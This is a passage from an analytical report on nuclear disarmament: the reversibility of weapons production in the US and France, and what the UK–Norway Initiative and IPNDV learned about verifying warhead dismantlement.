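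Los Alamos made about 30 plutonium pits for the W88 warhead between 2007 and 2011 and then stopped. In 2024 it completed its first pit for the W87-1, a new warhead for land-based missiles. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons complex, wants to be able to make 80 pits a year. The plan is to make 30 a year at Los Alamos and 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. At Savannah River, the NNSA is converting an unfinished factory that was meant to turn surplus weapons plutonium into MOX reactor fuel.

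Congress set legal targets of at least 10 pits in fiscal year 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether the NNSA had met the requirement, a spokesman declined to say, because the answer was classified. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Congress that Los Alamos had "just begun" production, Salem (2026) reported in *EnergySec* in April. The article's headline gives goals of 100 pits during the current administration and 80 a year by 2030.

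The second goal looks doubtful. SRS Watch's *GAO: SRS Plutonium Bomb Plant Delays Mount* (2026), from a group that monitors the Savannah River Site, cites the auditors as saying that operations there have slipped to 2035. If so, Los Alamos would have to make far more than its planned 30 a year for the country to reach 80 by 2030. The Arms Control Association's *NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings* puts the construction cost of the Savannah River plant at $25 billion, a figure the NNSA calls a "budgetary placeholder". Republican Senator John Kennedy has asked whether the country needs two plants.

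GAO reports that, as of April 2026, the NNSA had not estimated the total cost of restoring pit production in a way that met GAO's standards. Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) adds that the agency had not produced the integrated schedule for plutonium work that GAO requested in 2020.

Lost skill probably explains only part of this delay. The auditors' complaints concern buildings, designs, budgets and schedules. The United States also had little urgent need for new pits, since it had thousands in store, and JASON, a panel of scientific advisers, found in 2006 that most types should last at least a century. The NNSA has to meet modern safety rules, and its pits have to satisfy designers who cannot test them. A government that wanted ten bombs in an emergency could relax most of these conditions. Mayhew and colleagues estimated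 that a state without a pit plant would need several years. The American case does not show that they were wrong, because the United States was restoring an industry at its own pace.

### Fogbank

The clearest example of forgotten knowledge involves Fogbank, the code name of a secret material in the W76 warhead, which American submarines carry. Workers at Oak Ridge made it until 1989, and the government then closed the plant. From 2000 the NNSA needed more of it to refurbish old warheads. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone with experience of making it had retired or left. The problems with Fogbank added $69 million to the cost of the refurbishment and delayed it by at least a year.

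Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process as closely as they could, but the product was not right. Los Alamos explained in 2009 that the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. Modern purification removed the impurity. The workers of the 1980s had not known it mattered, so they could not have recorded its role or taught it to others.

The Fogbank case supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument and goes slightly beyond it, because nobody had known the missing fact. But the engineers solved the problem within a few years, with the help of surviving records and a working weapons laboratory. Fogbank was also made for an advanced thermonuclear warhead. Early bombs did not use it, so a disarmed state could build a bomb without it.

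### What France closed and what it kept

France deliberately gave up production by closing its plants at Marcoule and Pierrelatte. It described the €6 billion decommissioning, which began in 1996, as "complete and irreversible", a description that Norway and the United Kingdom quote. In 1996 France also ended nuclear testing and decided to dismantle its test site on the Pacific atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa.

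Rebuilding those plants would be slow and expensive. But France kept roughly 290 warheads, its stocks of military plutonium and uranium, the laboratories that design warheads and the centre at Valduc that makes them. It replaced testing with computer simulation and large experimental machines. It also has a civilian reprocessing plant at La Hague and a modern centrifuge plant beside the old Pierrelatte works. A treaty restricts the centrifuges to peaceful use, so a return to military enrichment would face legal as well as technical obstacles.

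In Ritchie's terms, France ended two practices while maintaining the rest of the system. It lost the ability to make new weapons material in dedicated plants and to test in the Pacific, but it kept the ability to build nuclear weapons. The €6 billion is a poor measure of irreversibility, since France would have had to clean up the radioactive plants whenever it retired them.

### Why a disarmed state might be different

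None of these countries had disarmed and then tried to start again. The United States and France kept experts, records and working weapons throughout, so their engineers could take an old warhead apart or call a retired colleague. A state that disarmed thirty years ago might have none of these. The American cases may therefore make rebuilding look easier than it would be for such a state.

The American experience could also make rebuilding a weapon look harder than it would be. Engineers had to match an existing design closely enough to certify the result without a nuclear test, and the country had thousands of warheads and could wait. A government rebuilding in a crisis would probably accept a heavier, less reliable weapon, and it might test one. These two biases point in opposite directions, and no known case shows which is larger. South Africa disarmed but has never tried to rearm.

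That uncertainty is a reason not to rely on lost skills as the main barrier to rearmament. Mayhew and colleagues could not estimate how much delay closing design laboratories would cause. Control of uranium and plutonium is a firmer barrier. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves wanted disarmament to combine the loss of skills with control of material and a change in how states see their interests.

### Codes, archives and new machines

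Since 1995 the weapons laboratories have moved a great deal of their knowledge into computers. The anthropologist Gusterson (2005), who studied weapons scientists, describes older designers trying to train successors through simulation. They were also working out how to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had long sat in filing cabinets, and how to convert old codes for newer computers.

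Computer codes make a country less likely to lose its explicit knowledge of nuclear weapons, and they turn some of what used to be judgement into software. They also make that knowledge harder to remove. A code is a file, like the weights of an AI model, and inspectors who watched a government delete one could not prove that no copy remained.

A weapons simulation code is less useful without experienced designers. Designers adjusted their codes to match particular tests, so the results are most reliable for weapons similar to those tested. During a voluntary halt to testing from 1958 to 1961, staff at the weapons laboratories began to trust their calculations more, especially after senior colleagues left. When testing resumed, they found that they had badly underestimated the effect of tritium decay on some weapons. Computers are now far better and designers understand that effect, but a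 team with no experienced colleagues would have trouble knowing when to doubt a code's results.

New manufacturing tools have a similar effect on production. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that computer-controlled machine tools reduced the dependence on skilled machinists without ending it. In 2015 the political scientists Matthew Kroenig and Tristan Volpe argued that 3D printing could make it easier for states to produce sensitive parts and harder for others to detect this. If they are right, states will be able to rebuild weapons faster and others will have less warning. A printer or machine tool can reproduce a shape from a stored file, but its operator still has to work out why a part fails when the file and records are correct, as the Fogbank engineers did.

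## What did the UK–Norway Initiative find out about checking a warhead's dismantlement?

Every estimate of how long a disarmed state would need to rebuild assumes the state dismantled its old warheads. Other governments will want to check, but the NPT limits what they may learn. Under Article I, a nuclear-weapon state must not help other countries to make nuclear weapons, and under Article II the others must not seek or accept such help. If a Norwegian inspector learned the design of a British warhead, both governments could breach the treaty. But an inspector who knows nothing about the warhead will struggle to tell it from a dummy.

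The UK–Norway Initiative was the first joint attempt by a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state to work on verifying warhead dismantlement. Britain had offered at the 2005 review conference to cooperate with other countries on verification. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority, the British defence ministry and VERTIC began arranging a technical exchange in late 2006. Four Norwegian institutes, the defence ministry and the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes British warheads, started research in 2007, with VERTIC as the independent observer. In VERTIC's report, Cliff and colleagues describe the mishaps more frankly than the governments do in theirs.

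In the exercises, the partners chose to have inspectors track the warhead only from when it entered the dismantlement plant until its pit reached a monitored store. Reistad's *Disarmament Verification* places this work between the American–Russian START treaties, which dealt with deployed weapons, and the arrangements for material after dismantlement, such as the Trilateral Initiative and the Russian uranium sale.

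### Torland and Luvania

The planners invented two countries, Torland and Luvania. Torland had ten nuclear bombs left, of a type called Odin, and invited Luvania, a non-nuclear-weapon state, to verify the dismantlement of one. Norway played Torland and Britain played Luvania, reversing their real roles. This reduced the risk of leaking real secrets and let each side see the problem from the other's position. The exercises took place at a Norwegian nuclear site, using a mock-up of the Odin that contained cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope that is useless as a nuclear explosive, instead of plutonium. The arrangement was safe, but the Norwegian hosts had no real warhead secrets and had to decide for themselves what to protect.

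After a rehearsal in November 2008, the British team made a familiarisation visit in December. They toured the explosives stores, the dismantlement area and the final store, looking for points where someone could slip material out. Then they negotiated the terms of managed access, the rules that let inspectors into a sensitive site while protecting its secrets. *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (Reistad, Burjan and colleagues, 2009) lists the hosts' negotiating habits, such as agreeing to things only "in principle".

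The inspectors asked to measure the bomb outside its container, arguing that this would prove the reading came from the bomb and not from something else inside. The hosts suspected a ploy and refused, and the inspectors admitted that they had partly wanted a longer look at the bomb's shape.

The agreed text turned out to be too vague, so the planners filled the gaps at a meeting outside the game and issued the result as minutes. Many of the British players never read them, which may explain some of the confusion six months later.

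### The monitoring visit of June 2009

Norwegian staff took the bomb apart over several days, out of the inspectors' sight, because in a real dismantlement the parts would reveal the design. The inspectors first confirmed that the work area held nothing radioactive and sealed it. They then checked every person and container that went in or out, except the sealed containers that the hosts said held the weapon or its pit. After each stage they used an information barrier, which shows only a pass or fail, to confirm that the pit's container gave the expected reading. They used ordinary detectors to confirm that all the other containers held no radioactive material. If only one container going in and one coming out was radioactive, the hosts had probably not diverted anything in between.

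| Measure | How the inspectors used it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation sweeps | Hand-held gamma and neutron detectors, before and after the work | Very slow; covered tools could have hidden a shielded container |
| Seals | Commercial seals with glitter set in adhesive, photographed and compared by computer | Some peeled off painted walls; vehicles were almost impossible to seal |
| Cameras | Imagined footage of ceilings and unused exits | Nobody installed any; a real weapons plant might not allow them |
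| Documents | An edited history of the bomb, with serial numbers and dimensions | Easy to forge |

The hosts had supplied the seals, so the inspectors added glitter to them. Each pattern was random, so the hosts could not replace a seal with an identical one.

The hosts also supplied the detectors, notepads and pens, and read the inspectors' notes before releasing them. They required a search and a change of clothes, partly to stop anyone from taking out tiny samples of material. Several inspectors with bad colds could not bring in tissues.

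Many of the problems involved people. The two sides had agreed that Torland's staff would take all the measurements, but the inspectors took them all because of a misunderstanding. The inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts and measured containers unsupervised. An employee who had not heard about the exercise pulled on a sealed door, and only the imaginary camera footage accounted for the disturbed seal.

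Luvania nevertheless reported high confidence that the declared object had gone through the whole process. Torland was satisfied that it had given away no secrets, which is hard to reconcile with its loss of control over the measurements. A host with real secrets would surely have been more worried. Luvania's confidence also calls for caution, because the planners had not asked anyone to cheat. Field Test 34, an American trial in 1967, did include cheating by the hosts.

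### A less helpful host

The partners ran another exercise in December 2010, this time at an AWE site in Britain. Britain played Torland and Norway played Luvania. The planners told the British hosts to put security first, act as if they had no experience of inspections, and volunteer no information. The exercise covered only a familiarisation visit to a building where a warhead would arrive for dismantlement, and AWE staff staged it in a low-security area with realistic checkpoints.

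According to the initiative's report on this exercise, *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative*, the hosts refused to provide floor plans, allow satellite-navigation readings, or explain how the warhead's container was made. They cited explosives and radiation rules for limiting each visit to four inspectors and 75 minutes, but they also wanted small, short visits because these are easier to control. The inspectors thought the 75 minutes covered only their time in the room with the container, but the hosts counted time anywhere in the building, so the inspectors spent part of it changing into protective clothing.

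The Norwegians completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results. They could not work out how someone might remove material from the building, or how the work done there fitted into the rest of the dismantlement. *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019) reports that some of them called the exercise a turning point, because it convinced them that Britain's security objections were genuine.

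The Initiative concluded that a cooperative host makes inspections easier and raises confidence. Comparing the exercises gives only modest support for this, because the teams, the site and the type of visit changed along with the host's attitude. A government that meant to cheat would also have every reason to appear cooperative, so the added confidence could be misplaced. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) warns that inspectors may mistake trust in their hosts for confidence in the process.

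King's College London, which from 2013 helped the partners run exercises with students, defined confidence as a judgement based on evidence and trust as a belief about someone's motives. By these definitions, the 2009 inspectors' high confidence was probably partly trust. The two governments wanted a system that would produce high confidence even between states that do not trust each other, but none of their exercises showed that they had such a system.

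### How the information barrier works

By 2015 the information barrier had developed from a cobalt detector into an instrument for plutonium. It works in four steps:

1. A germanium detector beside the sealed container picks up gamma rays. Each radioactive isotope emits rays of particular energies.
2. An electronic unit records the energies. The full record is secret because it could reveal the exact composition of the material.
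3. Software uses the record to estimate the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 and compares it with a threshold that both sides have agreed.
4. The unit shows a pass or a fail. The 2009 version used a green or red light and then deleted the data.

The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 distinguishes weapons plutonium from most other plutonium. Inside a reactor, some plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Weapons makers prefer plutonium with little plutonium-240, so they take the fuel out early.

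If the two sides set the threshold at 10 to 1, plutonium with 93% plutonium-239 and 6% plutonium-240 has a ratio of 15.5 and passes. Plutonium from a power station's spent fuel, with perhaps 60% and 24%, has a ratio of 2.5 and fails. The inspectors learn that the first sample's ratio is above 10, but not whether it is 11 or 18.

The ratio is the same for a gram of plutonium as for a kilogram, so a host could remove much of the plutonium from a warhead and still pass, if enough remained for a clear signal. The British and Norwegian partners wanted to add a test for a minimum mass, as the Trilateral Initiative had planned. Inspectors can apply such a test only if the host has declared a minimum, and a host may consider even that too revealing.

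In autumn 2012 the partners tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, with European inspectors present. The samples weighed hundreds of grams and had a range of ratios. The team then improved the calculation and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standards. They used the results to estimate how often the device would wrongly pass or fail a sample in a laboratory.

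Even a small error rate would matter. If the device wrongly failed one genuine warhead in 100, inspectors checking 100 genuine warheads would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of at least one false alarm. They could not look at the data to find out what had happened. Repeating the measurement would help if the errors were random, but not if something in the container caused them.

### Trusting a device the other side has handled

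The host worries that the device will record or transmit secrets, and the inspectors worry that somebody has rigged it to pass everything, so each side would like to build it and keep the other away from it. Nuclear-weapon states have generally insisted on making any equipment that touches their warheads. Once the device has measured a warhead, its processor may hold secrets, so the inspectors cannot take the processor away to examine it.

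When Norwegian experts reviewed Britain's earlier research before the project began, they warned that non-nuclear-weapon states might distrust a barrier that only nuclear-weapon states had developed, even if it worked. The partners therefore designed theirs together from the start, agreeing on what it would measure, how it would do its calculations and which parts it would use. AWE built one prototype and two Norwegian institutes built another. They used ordinary commercial components in replaceable modules, so that either side could take a module apart and look for changes. They also wrote the software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in code much closer to the machine's own, to see which was easier to check.

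Joint design cannot stop someone from tampering later. Cliff and colleagues suggest that the host make several copies and let the inspectors choose some at random to take away and examine, while the rest stay under seal for use. If the host had rigged five of ten copies and the inspectors examined three, the chance that all three were clean would be 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8, or one in twelve.

That calculation assumes that an examination would reveal the tampering and that nobody can swap the remaining copies. In the 2010 exercise, the partners tried random selection with seals, which are much simpler than a radiation detector. The inspectors took one set away for testing, while the hosts held the other in a clear bag that both sides were supposed to watch. Both sides lost sight of the bag several times before the seals reached the container.

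Inspectors also did poorly at detecting deliberate cheating. In Field Test 34, the hosts altered instruments to give false readings of the material's purity, and inspectors detected about 4% of the cheating. Cliff and colleagues point out that the chance of catching at least one of 20 such attempts would still be about 56%, a risk high enough to deter a cheat, according to the American report. This is some reassurance if a state has to cheat many times, but much less if a single altered device could pass a whole series of warheads.

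The connection between the detector and the barrier was another weakness. The detector picks up everything, and someone could copy or change its signal before it reached the software. In 2016 the partners finished the project and published the designs, code and test results, so other researchers can look for such weaknesses. They described the device as a research tool and did not claim it was ready for inspections.

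### Is it really a warhead?

A barrier can confirm that a container holds plutonium of the right kind, and seals can show that the same container moved from one room to the next. Neither proves that the object was a warhead when inspectors first saw it, which specialists call the initialisation problem. If Torland had presented a convincing dummy and hidden the real bomb, Luvania could have carried out every step correctly and verified the destruction of a fake, while Torland kept its bomb and had no need to rebuild anything.

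Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledged in 2010 that nothing the inspectors did could confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. Measuring more properties would make a fake harder to produce, but the two countries thought that this kind of measurement could only ever show that an object was consistent with a warhead. Documents add little unless inspectors can link them to measurements.

A more promising idea is to start tracking warheads earlier. Several inspectors in 2009 complained that their tracking had started too late, and Cliff and colleagues would like it to begin when crews take the warhead off its missile or aircraft. A state would be taking a serious risk by keeping dummies on its missiles for years to fool inspectors later. But this argument is weaker for warheads that have been in storage for a long time, and inspectors would need access to military bases as well as the dismantlement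 plant.

The partners discussed the problem with officials from 12 non-nuclear-weapon states and the United States at a workshop in London in December 2011. *The UK – Norway Initiative*, their report on the workshop, says the delegates asked how much confidence is enough, since certainty is impossible, but did not settle the question. The delegates also considered a special building for verified dismantlement, which would keep inspectors away from other secret work, but thought it would probably cost too much. Cliff and colleagues had thought the idea worth serious study. A dedicated building would make it easier to track the object, but inspectors would still need to know what the host had brought inside.

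The exercises also ended with the pit intact in a store, so Torland could still have rearmed fairly easily. The Initiative did not examine how long that would take or how quickly inspectors would notice a missing pit. Its seals were adequate for a few days, but a store might have to hold pits for decades, and the partners said longer periods would require new ideas. The exercises followed one notional bomb, so they did not test whether a country had declared all its warheads. A state that verifiably dismantled one bomb but kept an undeclared one would have given up very little.

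### How serious was Britain?

In 2019 Tom Plant, then at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, published a critical review of all Britain's research on verifying disarmament. He had helped to present the barrier project to other governments in 2016. The foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, had said in 2007 that she wanted Britain to be a "disarmament laboratory". Plant asked whether it had instead become a laboratory for the diplomacy of disarmament, and gave Britain a "mixed scorecard".

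He based part of his case on cost, estimating the research budget at £2–3 million a year, less than 0.01% of government spending on nuclear weapons. That percentage appears to compare one year of research with ten years of weapons spending. Using his own figure for weapons spending, more than £40 billion over a decade, the share is closer to 0.06%, which is still tiny.

Plant also compares the Norwegian project with Britain's much less publicized work with the United States, which began in 2000. In 2011 Britain and the United States monitored the dismantlement of a detailed mock-up containing real fissile material at a working British weapons plant. Plant thinks the first few years of work with Norway were valuable mainly because the work happened at all, and that it advanced mutual understanding more than technology. He also thinks the motives were partly political, since the research helped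 Labour governments reassure their own anti-nuclear MPs and gave Britain something to offer at NPT conferences when it felt unable to cut its arsenal much further.

The contrast is partly due to legal limits. Britain and the United States can share warhead secrets under a 1958 agreement, but sharing them with Norway would break the NPT. Cliff and colleagues also report that Britain mainly wanted to show non-nuclear-weapon states how complicated it is to verify dismantlement, and regarded workable procedures as a bonus. The Initiative did well by that standard. A sceptic could reply that a government that intends to keep its weapons also benefits from teaching other countries to be patient about secrecy.

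Plant argues that politics can change faster than weapons and buildings, so a small budget isn't justified just because Britain probably won't join an arms control treaty soon. Replacement British warheads might still be in service in the last quarter of this century, so he wants the designers of those warheads and of new warhead plants to plan for inspectors now.

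## What has the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification worked out?

The UK–Norway exercises followed one imaginary bomb for a few days at one site, and the two governments were friends. A treaty to eliminate nuclear weapons would involve many countries, some of them hostile to each other, and inspectors would have to follow each warhead from its missile to the disposal of its material. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) has worked on this larger task since December 2014. Its members write and test procedures for future negotiators to start from, but they do not negotiate treaties or carry out inspections themselves.

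### Who takes part

In late 2013 officials at the US State Department began planning an informal group of countries to study verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, was already working on the subject with officials from the United States, Britain, Norway and Sweden. Hinderstein (2024), who led NTI's project, recalls in *Acting Principal Deputy Administrator Corey Hinderstein Remarks* that more than 40 experts took part and that the UK–Norway Initiative had helped to inspire it. The experts recommended that countries look for the gaps in verification together, and in December 2014 the State Department launched the partnership with NTI.

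Switzerland and the United States' *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024), a working paper for an NPT meeting, lists 30 countries and the European Union as partners. Three of them are nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Britain and France. China and Russia attended some early activities as observers (IPNDV, *Phase I Summary Report*, 2017), but neither is on the 2024 list. Neither document lists India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea or South Africa, the only country that has built a nuclear arsenal and dismantled it, as a participant. Russia's absence probably matters most, because Russia has the largest arsenal and has been especially protective of its warhead stores, so rules that satisfy British and French security officers might not satisfy Russian ones.

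Russia and China did send experts to the first of two groups that the United Nations set up on the same subject. That group met in 2018 and 2019 to consider how verification can advance disarmament. It agreed that verification is essential to reaching a world without nuclear weapons, and that negotiators would have to settle its form case by case. The second group took up the remaining issues in 2022 and finished on 19 May 2023. Both groups adopted their reports by consensus (Vienna Group of Ten, *Addressing "Vienna issues"*, 2024). The Vienna Group, made up of about ten mostly Western governments, expects the second report to give practical work "a solid conceptual basis". The two UN groups agreed on principles but left the procedures to others.

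In the partnership's first phase, from 2015 to 2017, its members drew up a model of dismantlement. Over the next two years they tried out parts of the model in exercises. In the third phase, which began in 2020 and was due to end in 2025, they looked at how inspections would run in a working military environment. In May 2024 Switzerland and the United States said that all the partners were committed to continuing and hoped to start a fourth phase in early 2026. They also wanted the 2026 review conference to endorse work of this kind, but the conference did not agree on any document.

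American support was firm in June 2024 under the Biden administration, when Hinderstein, by then acting deputy head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, said that her agency looked forward to "sustaining and even growing" its part. The American delegate's dismissive remark about disarmament at the 2026 conference suggests less enthusiasm under the Trump administration, though it is not evidence that the United States has withdrawn. Separately, *Exploring verification pathways* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, announced a meeting in Geneva on 10 December 2026 at which an expert panel would present six memos on verification.

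### Fourteen steps

The partnership's best-known product is a 14-step model of a warhead's life after retirement. The partners assumed that the owner would make a declaration at every step.

| Steps | What the owner does | What inspectors would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Takes the weapon off its missile or aircraft, stores it at the base, then moves it to long-term storage and on to the dismantlement plant | Track it from the base; the partners left the details for later phases |
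| 6–7 | Stores the weapon at the plant and moves it to the dismantlement area | Check its identity and seals; measure it for fissile material and explosives |
| 8 | Takes the weapon apart | Search the area before and after; watch the exits; measure what comes out |
| 9–10 | Moves the parts to a store at the plant | Recheck seals; repeat measurements from time to time |
| 11–14 | Moves the parts to other stores and finally disposes of them | Track the parts until disposal; the details again came later |

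The partners began with steps 6 to 10 because they considered dismantlement the hardest part to verify. Suppose a state declares one warhead for dismantlement, and it arrives at the plant in a sealed container. The inspectors compare the container's tag with the declaration and the owner's records. They attach their own seals and check the storeroom for unknown exits. Then they measure the container for fissile material and high explosive, using an information barrier to hide the details.

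Staff now move the container to the dismantlement area. The inspectors may not watch, because the route and handling of a nuclear weapon are secret for security reasons. Instead, they check the container's seals when it arrives. They have already searched the area with radiation and explosives detectors, and there are monitors at the doors. The staff go in with the container and take the warhead apart while the inspectors wait outside.

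Two kinds of container come out of the dismantlement area, some holding fissile material and others holding explosive. The inspectors measure and seal each one, then search the empty area again for anything left behind. After another unobserved move, the containers go into a guarded store, where the inspectors return periodically to repeat the measurements. The separate containers are themselves evidence, because if plutonium and explosive went in together and came out apart, a weapon has probably been dismantled.

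IPNDV accepted that inspectors who cannot see the dismantlement can never be completely certain that nothing was diverted. They would have to rely on many indirect observations, each of which reduces the doubt. If three independent checks each had a 30% chance of missing a substitution, the chance that all three missed it would be 0.3³, or under 3%. The checks would not be independent if one deception could defeat several of them, as a good dummy would by getting past all the later seals and searches.

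### What the instruments can and cannot tell

Plutonium is the easiest of the three materials to confirm because it gives off neutrons and penetrating gamma rays that reach a detector outside the container. HEU emits few neutrons, and its main gamma rays are so weak that a modest thickness of metal stops them. Inspectors could fire neutrons into the container and measure the response, but a host may not want that done beside high explosive. In 2017 the partners listed techniques that still needed to be developed, including a way to measure the enrichment and minimum mass of uranium in a closed container from the uranium's own radiation.

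Explosives are harder still because they are not radioactive. The usual way to find them is to wipe a surface and test for traces, which proves little about what is inside a sealed box. The partners wanted a method that would detect explosive through the container wall and show that at least an agreed amount was present.

They were also interested in templates. An instrument records a radiation pattern from one warhead, and inspectors check whether later warheads of the same type match it, without seeing the pattern. A template would be harder to fool than a test for plutonium alone. However, the first warhead has to be genuine, so the initialisation problem that Britain and Norway met remains for that one warhead. Inspectors might choose it at random from missiles on duty.

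Under a multilateral treaty, most parties would have nobody present at an inspection, a difficulty Britain and Norway did not face. The partners therefore proposed a common protocol setting out the goals and permitted methods of inspection, with a separate agreement for each plant that a body representing all the parties would approve. Inspectors and hosts would write up each visit in an agreed format, and the other governments would use these reports to judge compliance. A host could still argue for generous exceptions in its own plant's agreement, but its rivals on that body would have to accept them.

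### The 2018 paper on irreversibility

A weapon's owner could complete the first 13 steps under faultless inspection and still have an intact pit, so the partnership could not really avoid the question of irreversibility.

Norway raised the issue of irreversibility in the partnership. Hege Schultz Heireng, an adviser at the Norwegian radiation and nuclear safety authority, presented a paper at a 2017 meeting and later joined the working group on reductions, which looked at irreversibility across the 14 steps of disarmament, especially disposal. In NTI's *IPNDV Experts Tackle 14 Steps of Disarmament Lifecycle, Test Theories and Methods*, she explains that the Norwegians wanted to make the concept "less abstract and more practical". The partnership issued the paper, *Achieving Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, in January 2018. Wilton Park's *Contextualising irreversible nuclear disarmament*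 cites it as a "food-for-thought paper" from the working group on monitoring and verification objectives. It was meant for discussion, and no government promised to apply it.

The paper's four criteria are the cost, difficulty and time involved in reversing a measure, and the likelihood that others would detect the reversal. They turn a vague principle into things an analyst can estimate, but they can conflict. Putting stored warheads back on missiles is cheap, easy and fast, yet satellites might detect it if a state did it on a large scale. Building a small secret centrifuge plant would take far more money, skill and time, but might go undetected for years. The criteria alone do not establish which of the two original reductions is more irreversible.

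The partnership seems to put detection first. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), a journal article on what makes arms control last, credits it with a standard of "adequate irreversibility", which a country meets when it "cannot reverse its commitment without the observing country being made aware". The article cites the VERTIC study by Cliff and colleagues for those words, so the phrasing could be theirs. The standard fits the article's account of the 2018 paper, in which irreversibility includes being observable.

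Taken literally, this standard gives strange results. A country that keeps fifty pits in a store with working alarms and could rebuild its warheads in a month would pass, because everyone would know if it did. A country that has destroyed its pits and torn down its plants but lets nobody in to look would fail, although it might need five years to rearm. I suspect most governments would rather live beside the second country, or would at least want to know more before choosing.

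 "Made aware" has to mean aware early enough to respond, so the standard needs a minimum warning time beside it.

A better argument for treating transparency and verification as preconditions is that the cost, difficulty and time of undoing a reduction all depend on what the state has left, and outsiders can only estimate them if they know what that is. An estimate of five years is worthless if the state has a hidden store of pits. Transparency means the state declares what remains, and verification tests whether the declaration is true.

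*The Irreversibility Paradox* raises a different objection, that a standard a country either meets or fails conflicts with the growing view of irreversibility as a spectrum. The conflict is limited because governments can place measures on a scale and still decide how far along it is enough for a particular treaty.

### What the exercises tested

The partners' first trial was a one-day exercise on 27 June 2017. Members of the working groups went through steps 6 to 10 and discussed which techniques they would use at each, according to IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*. By the end, they thought some uncertainty was unavoidable.

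That same year the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, made up of Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States, ran an exercise code-named LETTERPRESS at RAF Honington, an air base in eastern England. A military base is a more realistic setting than the civilian site in Norway that Britain and Norway had used in 2009. IPNDV members toured Honington in December 2018 and heard from participants in the exercise. Alex Walker, a British official, told NTI he hoped they had found the lessons useful, but NTI's article does not list any.

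At their London meeting that month, the members ran a table-top exercise on checking a state's declaration of the warheads at its bases. They borrowed the rules of the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty, which limited tanks, aircraft and other non-nuclear arms, but could not say how inspectors should choose undeclared sites to visit or check warheads inside containers.

The chance of finding hidden warheads depends heavily on how inspectors choose sites. Suppose a state has 200 places where it could hide warheads, uses one of them, and must admit inspectors to ten a year. If the inspectors choose at random, they have a 5% chance of finding the store in any year and about a 40% chance over ten years (1 − 0.95^10), assuming the state never moves the warheads. With good intelligence, they might find it on the first visit.

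France and Germany went further with the Nuclear Disarmament Verification (NuDiVe) exercises at the Jülich research centre in Germany. They held the first in 2019 and another in 2022, after the pandemic had stopped the partners from meeting. According to IPNDV's *Phase II Summary Report*, the first was meant to assess technology options and verification approaches. France, a nuclear-weapon state, and Germany, a non-nuclear-weapon state, could not have hosted the exercises together with a real French warhead. Such exercises are good at exposing muddled procedures, as the British and Norwegians had found, but they provide little evidence of whether the instruments would work on a weapon.

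Other members tested instruments. The Belgian Nuclear Research Centre sponsored an experiment on confirming the presence or absence of fissile material, and Walker had expected it to be the first in his working group to use nuclear material. Confirming absence matters as much as confirming presence, because inspectors must show that no plutonium left the plant in a container marked as explosive. The Dutch research organisation TNO demonstrated ways of detecting explosives, which was the weakest point in the 2017 findings.

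Canadian Nuclear Laboratories demonstrated muon tomography. Muons are particles that come naturally from the upper atmosphere, and heavy elements deflect them more than light ones do. Detectors above and below a container can therefore reveal dense metal inside, including lead shielding, without adding any radiation. The method is slow because only about one muon a minute passes through each square centimetre. It also cannot distinguish HEU from depleted uranium, which is useless as bomb fuel, so a dummy made of depleted uranium might pass. A sharp image would reveal the weapon's shape, so the method would need an information barrier too.

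In 2017 the partners wrote that their options still needed validating in practical situations. By 2024 Switzerland and the United States described a "substantial toolkit" that members had tested and refined. But no multilateral team has yet monitored the dismantlement of a real warhead.

### What the model leaves out

In their first phase the partners assumed that the inspected state would cooperate fully, so they designed procedures that check what a state declares and largely leave out what it might conceal. They recognized this gap and called for "completeness" mechanisms to give assurance that there were no undeclared activities. In the third phase, which came closer to the problem, two working groups studied Ipindovia, an imaginary nuclear-weapon state with 500 warheads. One group assumed that it disarmed completely, and the other that it stayed at 500 under a treaty limit. A few hidden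 warheads would matter far more in the first case.

The 14 steps begin with a weapon that already exists, so they do not cover production. A state could dismantle fifty warheads a year under perfect inspection while building fifty more in another building. The working group on objectives concluded that dismantlement would lead to disarmament only if somebody could guarantee that no one was producing material for weapons. The partners have concentrated on warheads. Checking production would mean inspecting enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and pit workshops, including any that the state had not declared.

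The model also stops when the last component has gone for disposal. After that, inspectors would have no containers to follow and would have to look instead for new buildings, unusual purchases and people returning to old jobs.

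## Would a return to nuclear weapons be noticed in time?

Inspectors watching for new buildings, unusual purchases and people returning to old jobs would have to spot them early enough for other governments to act. Disarmament can withstand an attempt to reverse it if

rebuild time − detection delay > response time

The detection delay is how long others take to notice the return to nuclear weapons, so the left-hand side is the warning time. The response time is how long other governments need to agree on what is happening and do something effective about it.

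Irreversibility makes rebuilding weapons slower and verification helps detect it sooner, but how quickly other governments respond depends mostly on politics. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Other governments had 45 months of warning and spent much of that time negotiating, but did not prevent the test.

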